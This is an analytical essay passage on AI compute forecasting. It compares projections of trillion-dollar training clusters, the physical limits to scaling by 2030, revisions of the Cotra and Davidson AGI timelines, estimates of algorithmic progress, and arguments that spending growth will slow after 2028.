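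### AGI before the trillion

Aschenbrenner's best-known forecast, that AGI is plausible by 2027, doesn't require a trillion-dollar cluster. In the overview of *Situational Awareness*, he adds the 0.5 OOMs a year from computation to another 0.5 from better algorithms. He then allows for "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use more of the ability it already has, such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out tasks. Together these would produce another improvement by 2027 as large as the one he likens to a preschooler becoming a high-school student.

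He thinks a cluster costing about $100 billion or less will probably be enough for AGI. His table reaches that price between 2026 and 2028. The trillion-dollar cluster would come later and would be used to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), or AGI if that proved harder than he expected.

Spending still affects the timeline. If computation per dollar grows by 35% a year, cheaper chips supply 0.13 of the 0.5 OOMs a year that come from computation, and larger budgets supply the other 0.37. With budgets frozen, effective compute would grow by 0.63 OOMs a year instead of 1.0, and growth that would have taken four years would take a little over six. This estimate leaves out unhobbling, which requires comparatively little computation.

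Aschenbrenner's argument is weakest in the step from OOMs to AGI. Cotra and Davidson both estimated, however uncertainly, how much computation an advanced system would need. Aschenbrenner instead compares models with schoolchildren and assumes that another jump of the same size will be enough, so his date is open to doubt even if every sum in his table is correct.

### Altman's $7 trillion and Amodei's $100 billion

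In early 2024, Sam Altman was reportedly in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to expand the world's capacity for AI computing. Aschenbrenner writes that the number was "widely mocked" but finds it less crazy beside his own projections, in which the world invests more than that in 2030 alone. Altman's figure covered infrastructure for a whole industry, so it doesn't indicate what a single training run would cost.

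In an April 2024 interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*, which Cottier and colleagues cite, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year and up to $10 billion within the next two years. In a podcast interview with Nicolai Tangen that June, he said he thought runs costing $10 billion or $100 billion would happen in 2025, 2026 or perhaps 2027. If algorithms and chips also kept improving, he thought there was a good chance that models would by then be better than most people at most things.

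These figures were far too high for the first two years as budgets for a single run. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost about $500 million in total. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure for all purposes in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* (2026), so a $10 billion run would have used all of that. If Amodei meant the price of the cluster, however, his forecast of $10 billion was sound, since New Carlisle cost more than three times that.

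### Whether anyone could build it

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated how large a training run would be physically possible by 2030, leaving cost aside. Training computation had been growing fourfold a year. Six more years of that growth would take the largest run from about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 2 × 10²⁹, about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4. A similar factor separates GPT-4 from GPT-2. Epoch AI estimated four limits separately.

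| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run it allows, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Not a matter of supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run in 2030 by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained using 27 MW. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to use a quarter of the energy for the same work, less precise arithmetic to halve that again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 GW.

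On the supply side, American data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW and might reach 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the largest company would hold a third of this and could put 80% of its share into one run, which comes to 8 GW, just enough. The run would probably have to span several sites, which Epoch AI considered feasible because data centres need to exchange results only once for each batch of training data.

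Aschenbrenner's 100 GW is much higher partly because he assumed 1 kW per H100 equivalent throughout the decade, with no gain in efficiency. He thought natural gas could supply even that, with about 1,200 new wells and $100 billion of power stations, and blamed permits and climate commitments for most of the difficulty. Epoch AI was more cautious because new transmission lines take about ten years, and new power stations had recently waited five years on average for a grid connection. It agreed that the expense was manageable, since supplying the power would add about 40% to the cost of the chips in 2030.

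Chip supply was the next constraint. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs almost 20 million H100 equivalents, so if one lab can get a fifth of the world's supply, manufacturers must provide about 100 million in total. The shortages were in high-speed memory and in the packaging that joins memory to processor, and manufacturers were expanding both by between 30% and 100% a year. Silicon was not a bottleneck, because the H100s that Epoch AI expected Nvidia to ship in 2024 would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that type of chip.

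The data limit is the least certain. The largest known training sets held about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the web contains perhaps 500 trillion. Under the usual rule that a model should grow in proportion to its data, 30 times more text supports a model 30 times larger, and so a training run that uses 900 times more computation, about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Text from the web alone would therefore fall short of the target. Images, video, or text generated by models might close the gap, although generating text could double the computation a new model needs.

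Latency sets a limit because some steps in training must happen one after another. A model processes its data in batches, and each batch must pass through every layer in turn while the chips exchange results. Larger models have more layers and need more batches. Past a certain size, training couldn't finish within nine months even with unlimited chips, and Epoch AI took nine months as the longest practical run. This limit was at least ten times the target.

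Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would limit the size of runs first, followed by chips. The trend of fourfold yearly growth has roughly held so far. Extended from August 2024, it gives about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP by mid-2026, compared with 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest known run.

### From $1 trillion to $200 billion

Epoch AI put the hardware for such a run at about $200 billion, or half that if the run lasted six months instead of three. Aschenbrenner's cluster for the same year costs five times as much. It has 100 million H100 equivalents, compared with 30 million in Epoch AI's forecast, which accounts for a factor of 3.3. The remaining factor of 1.5 comes from the price per H100 equivalent, which is about $10,000 in his table and $6,700 in Epoch AI's. His price includes buildings and power, while Epoch AI's covers only hardware.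 The two forecasts therefore use fairly similar prices and differ mainly in how many chips the largest run will use.

The 2024 study pointed out that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, so a company that captured 1% of that would take in $600 billion a year, three times the cluster's price. It did not try to settle whether companies would pay for the cluster. As in GATE, the return depends on AI being able to replace a good deal of labour.

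Extrapolating the measured trends gives a range of dates for the first trillion-dollar cluster and a later range for a trillion-dollar training run. Each projection assumes that growth continues at the measured rate.

| What reaches $1 trillion | Starting point | Yearly growth | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster hardware | GPT-4's $800 million, 2023 | 2.5 times | End of 2030 |
| Same, at the ends of the 90% interval | Same | 3.0 or 2.1 times | 2029 or 2032 |
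| Cluster hardware | Epoch AI's $200 billion, 2030 | 1.9 times | 2032 |
| Amortised cost of one run | GPT-4's $40 million, 2023 | 2.4 times | 2034 |

Aschenbrenner's date for the cluster is thus close to what Cottier and colleagues' data imply, although he used a rougher method. The slower rate of 1.9 is how fast the price of the hardware in the largest clusters had been rising, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind.

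### The same trends a year later

*AI in 2030* assumes each trend will continue unless there is a clear reason for it to stop. It projects that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times the computation of those in 2025. The clusters would cost around $200 billion, a little under 1% of US GDP, and the amortised cost of developing one model would be in the billions. Epoch AI expects training costs to keep growing two- to threefold a year, and is fairly confident of this growth to 2028 because companies had already planned and begun to pay for the next generation of clusters.

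For the years after that, the argument depends on revenue, which the leading labs had been increasing two- to threefold a year. A lab that earned $10 billion in 2025 would earn $320 billion in 2030 if its revenue doubled each year, and $2.4 trillion if it tripled. Even $320 billion exceeds the price of the cluster, but the lab would also have to pay for inference, staff and other research. Epoch AI recognises that if capabilities stalled, investors might lose patience, and companies would then cut back on training and concentrate on serving their existing models.

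The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also treats continued growth until about 2030 as technically feasible. Few organisations besides Epoch AI collect the underlying data, so the report is not fully independent confirmation.

Growth could become harder around that date because the largest training run would need a much bigger share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 a frontier run used about 2.5% of installed capacity while it was in progress, and expected that capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year, or 64-fold by 2030. If the largest run grows 1,000-fold over the same period without lasting longer, it will need about 40% of the world's capacity. If capacity instead grows 2.5-fold a year, the pace at which chip sales were increasing in late 2026, the run will need about 26%, the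 same share the 2024 study thought the best-supplied company could obtain. In either case, the largest run could not keep growing much faster than total capacity for long, which is one of the arguments for expecting a slowdown after 2028.

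## 2025 and 2026: why the early dates came out too late

Training runs were still growing in 2025, and the dates of 2040 to 2052 from Davidson's and Cotra's models had begun to look late. That year John Crox updated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data on actual training runs. In 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used Crox's work to explain what had gone wrong in Cotra's forecast. He concluded that both forecasters had come close on spending and the price of computation, but had badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve.

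### Assumed and measured growth

Each figure below is a yearly growth factor. The last column combines Cottier and colleagues' rate for training costs with the Epoch AI figures that Crox used.

| Input | Cotra, after 2025 | Davidson, to 2030 | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 to 2.6 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Length of the run | No separate figure | No separate figure | 1.2 (projected) |
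| Physical computation | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.6 to 5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 1.3 | About 3 |
| Effective compute | 2.5 | 3.5 | 10.7 to 15 |

Epoch AI expected in 2024 that the largest runs would last three times as long by 2030, and this is the projection used for run length. Alexander says Cotra and Davidson ignored run length, which is a little unfair to Cotra. She priced computation by the FLOP, so a longer run costs more in her model. Run length is a separate factor only when "spending" means the price of the cluster. The estimates of 2.4 to 2.6 are for the cost of a run, so they already include its length.

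Davidson's spending growth rate was only slightly too low. Cotra's was further off, though she predicted a huge rise in spending at a time when the largest runs cost a few million dollars. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between assumed and measured growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude.

Alexander puts the assumed growth in effective compute at a factor of 3.6 a year and the measured growth at 10.7, while Crox gives 2.5 and about 12. Their assumed figures seem to come from different readings of Davidson's inputs. Multiplying the three factors in the table gives 3.5, close to Alexander's 3.6. Crox's 2.5 matches the result of treating Davidson's continuously compounded rates as ordinary yearly rates, with almost no improvement in hardware.

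The measured figures differ because Alexander multiplies separate trends to get physical computation growing 3.6 times a year, while Crox uses the lower end of Epoch AI's direct estimate of four to five times. The separate trends don't quite account for the direct estimate, since spending growth of 2.6 and hardware gains of 1.35 multiply to only 3.5, while Epoch AI's headline figure was 4.6.

This disagreement matters much less than the gap between either measured figure and the old assumptions. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ FLOP, and Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives 10³⁵ as Cotra's median requirement for human-level AI. The next table shows how long growth at a constant rate takes to cover those 12 orders of magnitude.

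| Yearly growth of effective compute | Years needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 times | 22 | 2042 |
| 8.3 times (3.6, with only the algorithmic rate corrected to 3) | 13 | 2033 |
| 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |
| 12 times | 11 | 2031 |

### Crox's two changes

Crox started with Davidson's forecast that AI could automate the whole economy in about 2040. Replacing the model's growth rates with Epoch AI's brought the date forward to late 2034. He also lowered the estimate of the computation needed for full automation with 2022 algorithms, from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². That change alone gives 2032, and the two together give late 2028. Together they save less time than the sum of their separate savings because, when growth is faster, each order of magnitude cut from the requirement saves less time.

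In his Astral Codex Ten review, Alexander attributes a revised date of 2030 to the new growth rates alone. By Crox's figures, those rates move the model's date by six years, and the lower requirement moves it by eight. Cutting the requirement by nearly four orders of magnitude clearly mattered here, although Alexander argues that the choice of requirement matters little beside exponential trends.

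Crox got the date of 2030 by averaging three scenarios that he worked out in spreadsheets. His central scenario reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028, the aggressive one in 2026 and the conservative one in 2035. The spreadsheets leave out most of the feedback from AI to research and investment, although Crox adds a speed-up by hand near the end. The average also gives little information about how likely each date is.

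None of the three needs a trillion-dollar training run. In the central scenario, the 2027 models are trained in data centres that cost about $10 billion. Even without help from AI researchers, Crox expected data centres costing about $50 billion to be enough in 2029. He assumed that growth in computation would start slowing in 2025, because each leading company would otherwise need to spend close to $1 trillion on data centres for training and inference after 2030. He thought such spending unlikely unless AI already seemed very close to AGI. He later accepted that his figures for individual data centres were too low. Amazon's New Carlisle site cost about $35 billion.

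### How much rests on the 2.5%

Crox based the lower requirement on a guess that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. He put their effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 20% automation takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another four. By that estimate, going from 2.5% to 100% takes about 5.4 orders of magnitude.

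The evidence for 2.5% is thin. In METR's tests, AI systems matched human researchers working for about four hours on a set of research engineering tasks, but nobody knows what share of a researcher's job such tasks represent. Crox also considered what researchers might pay for AI tools. Someone who earns $500,000 a year and would spend $500 a month on them values them at about 1% of their salary.

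The following table shows the wait from the end of 2024 for different values of the guess. It keeps Davidson's gaps and leaves out any help from AI in research.

| Share of tasks 2024 systems could automate | Requirement in FLOP | Wait at 12 times a year | Wait at 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 8 × 10³³ | 6.4 years | 17 years |
| 1% | 10³³ | 5.6 years | 15 years |
| 2.5% | 2 × 10³² | 5.0 years | 14 years |
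| 10% | 3 × 10³¹ | 4.1 years | 11 years |
| Davidson's original requirement | 10³⁶ | 8.3 years | 23 years |

A fortyfold change in the guess moves the date by little more than two years if effective compute keeps growing twelvefold. The date depends much more on Crox's decision to start from present systems instead of Davidson's original requirement. Crox's approach still relies on Davidson's estimate of the gap between 1% and 100%, which is no more certain than the original requirement. If that gap is eight orders of magnitude instead of six, the wait grows by almost two years at the fast rate and five at the slow one.

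Crox also uses the share of AI research that AI systems could do to estimate the requirement for the whole economy. Software research is probably easier to automate than most work, and Davidson thought in 2023 that AI could readily do less than 1% of economic tasks. If systems that could do 2.5% of AI research could do only 0.25% of all work, the first row is the better guide.

### One study of image classifiers

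Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They rebuilt six image-recognition programs from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 1.7 times a year.

She then slowed this to a halving every two to three years for most of her hypotheses, or roughly a 1.3-fold improvement a year. Her reason was that researchers had been able to work directly on a narrow test with a clear score, while nobody had yet trained a transformative model to practise on. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model and that there was "massive room for judgment".

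About 70% of the gap between her rate and the later estimate of three times a year comes from the study itself, and the rest from her adjustment. Alexander argues that the study's figure was low because image recognition was an old task where researchers had already found the easy improvements, while frontier AI had more room to improve. Hernandez and Brown had themselves found faster gains for some language and game-playing systems. But the field alone can't explain the low figure, because a 2022 estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, used in Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, found that computer vision algorithms had improved by 2.5 times a year, with an 80% interval of about 1.8 to 6.

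Alexander believes that correcting this one input would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. The earlier calculation of 2033 supports him, but it leaves out caps, and Cotra capped the total gain from algorithms at 1,000-fold in the middle of her three neural-network hypotheses. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they would reach that cap in a little over six years. The requirement would then stay at 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, which the largest training run on her budget doesn't reach until 2043. To get a date near 2030, she would have had to raise the cap as well as the rate.

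### How fast algorithms improve now

The later figure of three times a year comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. The study covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and looks only at pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other similar figures, Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold and an estimate of threefold based on the falling price of using open models.

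Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold. They combined results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, within which the training method stayed the same and only the computation changed. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computation. Among the best models of each period, capability rose by another 0.297 units a year that computation couldn't explain, so the yearly gain from algorithms is

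> e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Overall, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. If algorithms supplied 0.297, the other 0.25 would need computation to grow about 4.5-fold a year, which agrees well with Epoch AI's direct estimates. However, the result depends heavily on the choice of model family. Llama 2 gives a gain of about fourfold and Llama 3.1 about twentyfold.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about advanced AI. The paper tracks the smallest training run that could reach each level of capability between 2023 and 2025. The computation needed to reach the typical level fell by a factor of 16 each year, and a weighted average gives a factor of 60.

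These are rates for catching up with capabilities that another model already has. A developer can often do that with little computation by distillation, training a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model's training computation doesn't include the computation used to train the large one. Distillation doesn't show how much computation a developer would need to reach a capability that no model has yet, so MIRI's rates are a poor basis for dating the first AGI.

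In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI essay, Ho gives a personal best guess of tenfold a year for all training. This includes post-training, the later stage that teaches models to reason at length, among other things. The intervals below are of different kinds, so their widths aren't strictly comparable.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
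| Ho's 2024 study | Pre-training of language models | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Most capable models | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Same | Models with the most efficient algorithms | 9 times | 3 to 40 |
| MIRI | Catching up, forecast for the next year | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

Measured growth of 10.7 times a year is therefore less certain than it sounds, because it includes a factor of three for algorithmic progress that could easily be wrong. If that factor were 1.5, effective compute would grow about fivefold a year and take 16 years to cover Cotra's 12 orders of magnitude. If it were ten, effective compute would grow 36-fold a year and cover them by 2028.

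Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could produce gains this large. At tenfold a year, efficiency would have grown about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two models have broadly similar designs. Better data probably explains much of the gain, and AI companies now spend billions of dollars on data. Training budgets exclude that spending, so some of the progress that looks free was paid for from other budgets.

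Some gains also appear only in large training runs. An experiment that Epoch AI describes compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP, far beyond the range the researchers tested, gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. If the pattern holds, slower growth in budgets would also reduce the measured gains from algorithms.

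Estimates for hardware vary much less. Epoch AI estimates that computation per dollar grows 35% a year, or as much as 60% depending on the years covered, and 49% a year for AI chips since 2023. Over a decade, the difference between 35% and 60% compounds to a factor of 5.5, which equals only about nine months of growth if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year.

### Cheaper capability and larger budgets

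Better algorithms make any fixed capability cheaper, and over long periods the effect is enormous. Suppose AGI needs 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and a dollar buys 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025. The training run would cost about $150 billion in 2034 if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but more than $3 quadrillion, over thirty times world output, if it grows by a factor of 1.3 each year.

Developers can also use the same gains to build a more capable model, and so far they have. In Alexander's figures, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year while its price fell about 4.2-fold, so spending rose 2.5-fold. Efficiency may not have caused the rise, since competition and investors' hopes could have pushed budgets up anyway. But Davidson's model does link efficiency to spending, through an investors' wake-up that he dates to 2034. By 2023, Astral Codex Ten already considered that date far too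 conservative.

Very large budgets are harder to justify when rivals can catch up quickly. If training efficiency improved twentyfold a year, as MIRI forecasts, a rival could match a trillion-dollar model for $50 billion after one year and $2.5 billion after two, even if chips got no cheaper. The first developer would have to earn back its money very quickly, or expect an early lead to be worth far more than the model's ordinary sales.

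### Yudkowsky and nostalgebraist

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI rejected Cotra's method altogether. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky thought biological comparisons revealed very little about when AGI would arrive. He also expected a change of method too fundamental to count as better efficiency, much as nobody in 1900 could have built an aeroplane by spending more on existing designs.

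Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that no such change has come, and that progress has mostly followed the scaling laws. He sees reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, as too small a change to matter in a forecast that spans so many orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues call them a "paradigm shift" and find that the best models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024. But the speed-up began some months before reasoning models appeared, and developers still built those models on familiar large language models. The record so far favours Cotra on this point.

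Yudkowsky's argument about the date was stronger. He argued that AGI would arrive before the 2050s, because if existing methods were going to take that long, researchers would probably find a better one sooner. Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Alexander grants that this reasoning was basically right, although faster progress with existing methods, rather than a new one, brought forecasts forward.

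The objection to biological comparisons remains unresolved. Alexander points out that the extreme comparisons roughly cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one, a human brain working on tasks of hours to days, barely changes the result. But Crox's revised requirement is based on what present systems can do, not on the brain. A date near 2030 also matches only other people's forecasts, because there has been no arrival to compare it with. In 2023, Alexander suspected that forecasters adjust their inputs until the answer fits the prevailing mood, and the same suspicion applies to the revised models.

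The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model depended almost entirely on Moore's law continuing. That was an exaggeration for her original inputs, in which the training budget grows about 500-fold between 2025 and 2050 and computation per dollar grows about 1,000-fold. The claim fits the years after 2042 better, because her budget has reached its ceiling by then. At the measured rates, hardware improvements account for only about 15% of the growth in effective compute. Alexander replies that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law fails.

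nostalgebraist also warned in passing that Cotra's algorithmic forecast deserved even less trust, because she spent little time on it and relied on one paper. This turned out to be the more important criticism. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later added that the model was overconfident because it used fixed numbers instead of ranges for the algorithm and hardware rates. Cotra's own forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

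## 2025 and 2026: how long growth can last and what a slowdown would delay

Most forecasts that put advanced AI near 2030 assume that effective compute will keep growing about tenfold a year until then, and much of that growth comes from larger budgets. In 2024, Epoch AI found that the necessary chips and power could exist by 2030, but left open whether companies would pay for them. From 2025, several forecasters argued that spending would slow before the end of the decade, and others calculated how much a slowdown would delay advanced AI.

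### Longer lead times

*Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, gives one reason to expect a slowdown. The second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a thousand times as much would cost about $10 trillion. Because nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in computing power would earn, Edelman and Ho expect investors to expand about tenfold at a time, checking the returns from each step before paying for the next. Investors would therefore have to wait out the lead time of each step before starting another, and larger projects have longer lead times.

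| What the lab has to do | Value of its computing power | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Expand a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

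A cloud customer can reserve about a thousand chips a few days ahead, enough for a two-month training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta waited six months for 10,000 A100s. Crusoe, which is building a data centre for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, aimed to reach 1.2 GW two years after construction began. A chipmaker expanding a factory waits 12 to 18 months for machines from the Dutch company ASML, then has to install them and get them working reliably. TSMC expected to spend about three years building its factory in Arizona, and permits can add years.

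Between the top and bottom rows, the value of the computing power rises by a factor of 10,000 and the lead time by four to five years, so each tenfold increase adds about a year. Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had at least $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025 and was increasing it by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that pace, it would have $1 trillion worth around the end of 2030. With longer lead times, Edelman and Ho expect OpenAI to reach that amount in about 2035. The $1 trillion is the purchase price of all the computing power a lab uses, so it is much larger than the budget for any one training run.

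Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes only 1.8 orders of magnitude, which lengthens the lead time by 1.8 years. The delay in the forecast is longer because Edelman and Ho let the extra waiting accumulate from step to step. Their date can be roughly reproduced by assuming that growth slows in proportion to the lead time, so that a tenfold step takes twice as long when the lead time doubles. A tenfold step takes 2.9 years at OpenAI's pace. If the lead time starts at L years and gains a year with each order of magnitude, then growing by n orders of magnitude takes

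> years = 2.9 × (n + n² ÷ 2L)

With a starting lead time of one year, this gives about ten years, or 2035. But the table lists a lead time of two to three years at $15 billion. Starting from 2.5 years, the formula gives a little over seven years, or late 2032. The delay could therefore be about two years instead of five, even if every row of the table is right.

Some of the waits have also turned out shorter. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion site to pass 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030, but Meta now expects it to have computing capacity equal to 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on computation in 2026, more than the 2.2-fold increase Edelman and Ho had assumed.

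Edelman and Ho considered the objection that lead times can be cut. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, when a project of that size usually takes about two years. A government with enough political will could pay to speed up construction, companies can apply for permits before they have the money to build, and AI and robots might eventually make building faster. Edelman and Ho accept all this, and think the lead time might grow by only four months for each tenfold increase, but they doubt that anyone can shorten it enough to prevent a slowdown. Colossus is weak evidence against them at the largest scales, because xAI could buy chips from existing factories, while an order worth $300 billion would probably require new ones.

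Investors might also not need to wait for a finished product if tests became better at predicting what AI models would earn. The whole argument depends on how cautious investors are, and in 2026 they were paying for data centres well before they knew the returns.

### Taking a larger share of the chips

Slower growth in a lab's total computing power doesn't have to immediately slow the growth of its largest training runs. Edelman and Ho think labs could keep making these runs five times larger each year for another one or two years by giving them a larger share of the total. If spending grows by a factor of 2.2 and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, total computing power roughly triples. To sustain fivefold growth, the share going to the largest run would have to grow by a factor of about 1.6 a year. A lab that started by using a tenth of its R&D compute for final runs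 would be using about a quarter after two years.

Labs can also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's supply triples, they will have about 80% within five years. In October 2026, however, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If total supply grows at that rate, the two companies will reach 80% in about three years.

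After that, the leading labs' computing power can grow only about as fast as the world's supply of chips. To keep quadrupling it, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure each year, even with cheaper chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, that means over $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already making the economy grow much faster.

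### Nesov's projection to 2050

Vladimir Nesov made a similar argument about money in his 2025 online essay *Slowdown After 2028*. He compared the costs of the systems developers used to train their largest models in 2022 and 2024 with the cost of the system OpenAI would have at Abilene in 2026, then extended the trend. The costs include buildings and networking as well as chips.

| Year | Training system | Operations a second | Cost |
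|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s, used for GPT-4 | 7 × 10¹⁸ | Not estimated |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | $4 billion to $5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22 billion to $28 billion |
| 2028 | Trend | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Trend | 1.9 × 10²³ | $770 billion |

Computing power grows about 160-fold in the four years to 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Cost grows 2.35-fold a year, and the rest comes from chips that provide about 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year. Nesov thinks a $140 billion system in 2028 is just about plausible, but he doesn't think anyone will pay $770 billion for one in 2030 unless AI is far more useful by then.

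If the cost stays at $140 billion, computing power grows only as fast as chips improve. Between 2022 and 2028 it grows 2,000-fold. Repeating that at 1.4 times a year takes

> log 2,000 ÷ log 1.4 = 22.6 years

which is how Nesov arrives at about 2050. He thinks the later 2,000-fold increase would also achieve less than the earlier one, because developers will have run out of text. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small part of the network for each word. They need less computation than ordinary models for the same result, but more data. Nesov estimates that a very sparse model trained on the 2028 system would need about 1,400 trillion tokens. A developer with 100 trillion would have to use each of them 14 times, and repetition beyond about five times brings steadily smaller gains.

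Nesov also doubted that training models to reason would make up for this. In this training, a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. He cited experiments in which the trained model did better than the original when each had a few tries at a problem, but worse once each had many (somewhere between 8 and 400). That suggested the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. He expected the question to be settled by 2028. Coding agents have improved rapidly since he wrote, which makes his doubt look less justified.

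Nesov's ceiling on spending depends on how much AI companies can earn. Based on today's technology giants, he estimated that a company selling something mildly useful to everyone in the world earns about $100 billion a year. AI that could do people's jobs would compete for part of the tens of trillions of dollars that the world pays in wages. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the start of 2026 to nearly $45 billion by May. This is below Nesov's $100 billion, but it makes his commercial breakthrough easier to imagine than it was in 2025.

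### What Nesov's readers disputed

Readers of Nesov's essay mostly accepted that growth would slow, but disagreed about how much. One reader calculated growth from the supply of chips instead of money. For the next three years, he multiplied annual growth in chip performance (1.35), chip production (1.65) and the share of chips going to one training run (1.5) to get about 3.4 times a year, close to Nesov's estimate. After the slowdown, he expected production to grow 1.3 times a year and performance 1.2 times, for combined growth of about 1.56 times a year. Growth would then be 2.8 times slower than before, compared with 3.7 times slower in Nesov's essay.

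He suggested that part of the difference came from Nvidia's profit margins, which would shrink if demand stopped rising so fast. Nesov replied that margins made up at most about 60% of a training system's cost, so removing them entirely would save less than three of the 22 years. If prices fell before 2030, the contrast with the following decades would be even sharper.

Nesov did concede that the second 2,000-fold increase could come sooner, around 2045, if AI companies grew after a crash as technology companies did after the dot-com boom. The largest projects of that boom cost $19 billion to $26 billion in today's money, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could each spend about $80 billion a year. At a similar pace, an AI company might afford an $840 billion training system in 2050, and a single system would cost $1 trillion in the early 2050s.

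The disagreement about Moore's law matters more. Another reader pointed out that chip companies fund research from sales, so chips might almost stop improving if spending on them stopped growing. Nesov used the long-standing trend of 1.4 times a year and agreed that the slowdown would be worse if that trend failed. At 1.2 times a year, the second 2,000-fold increase would take about 42 years instead of 22.

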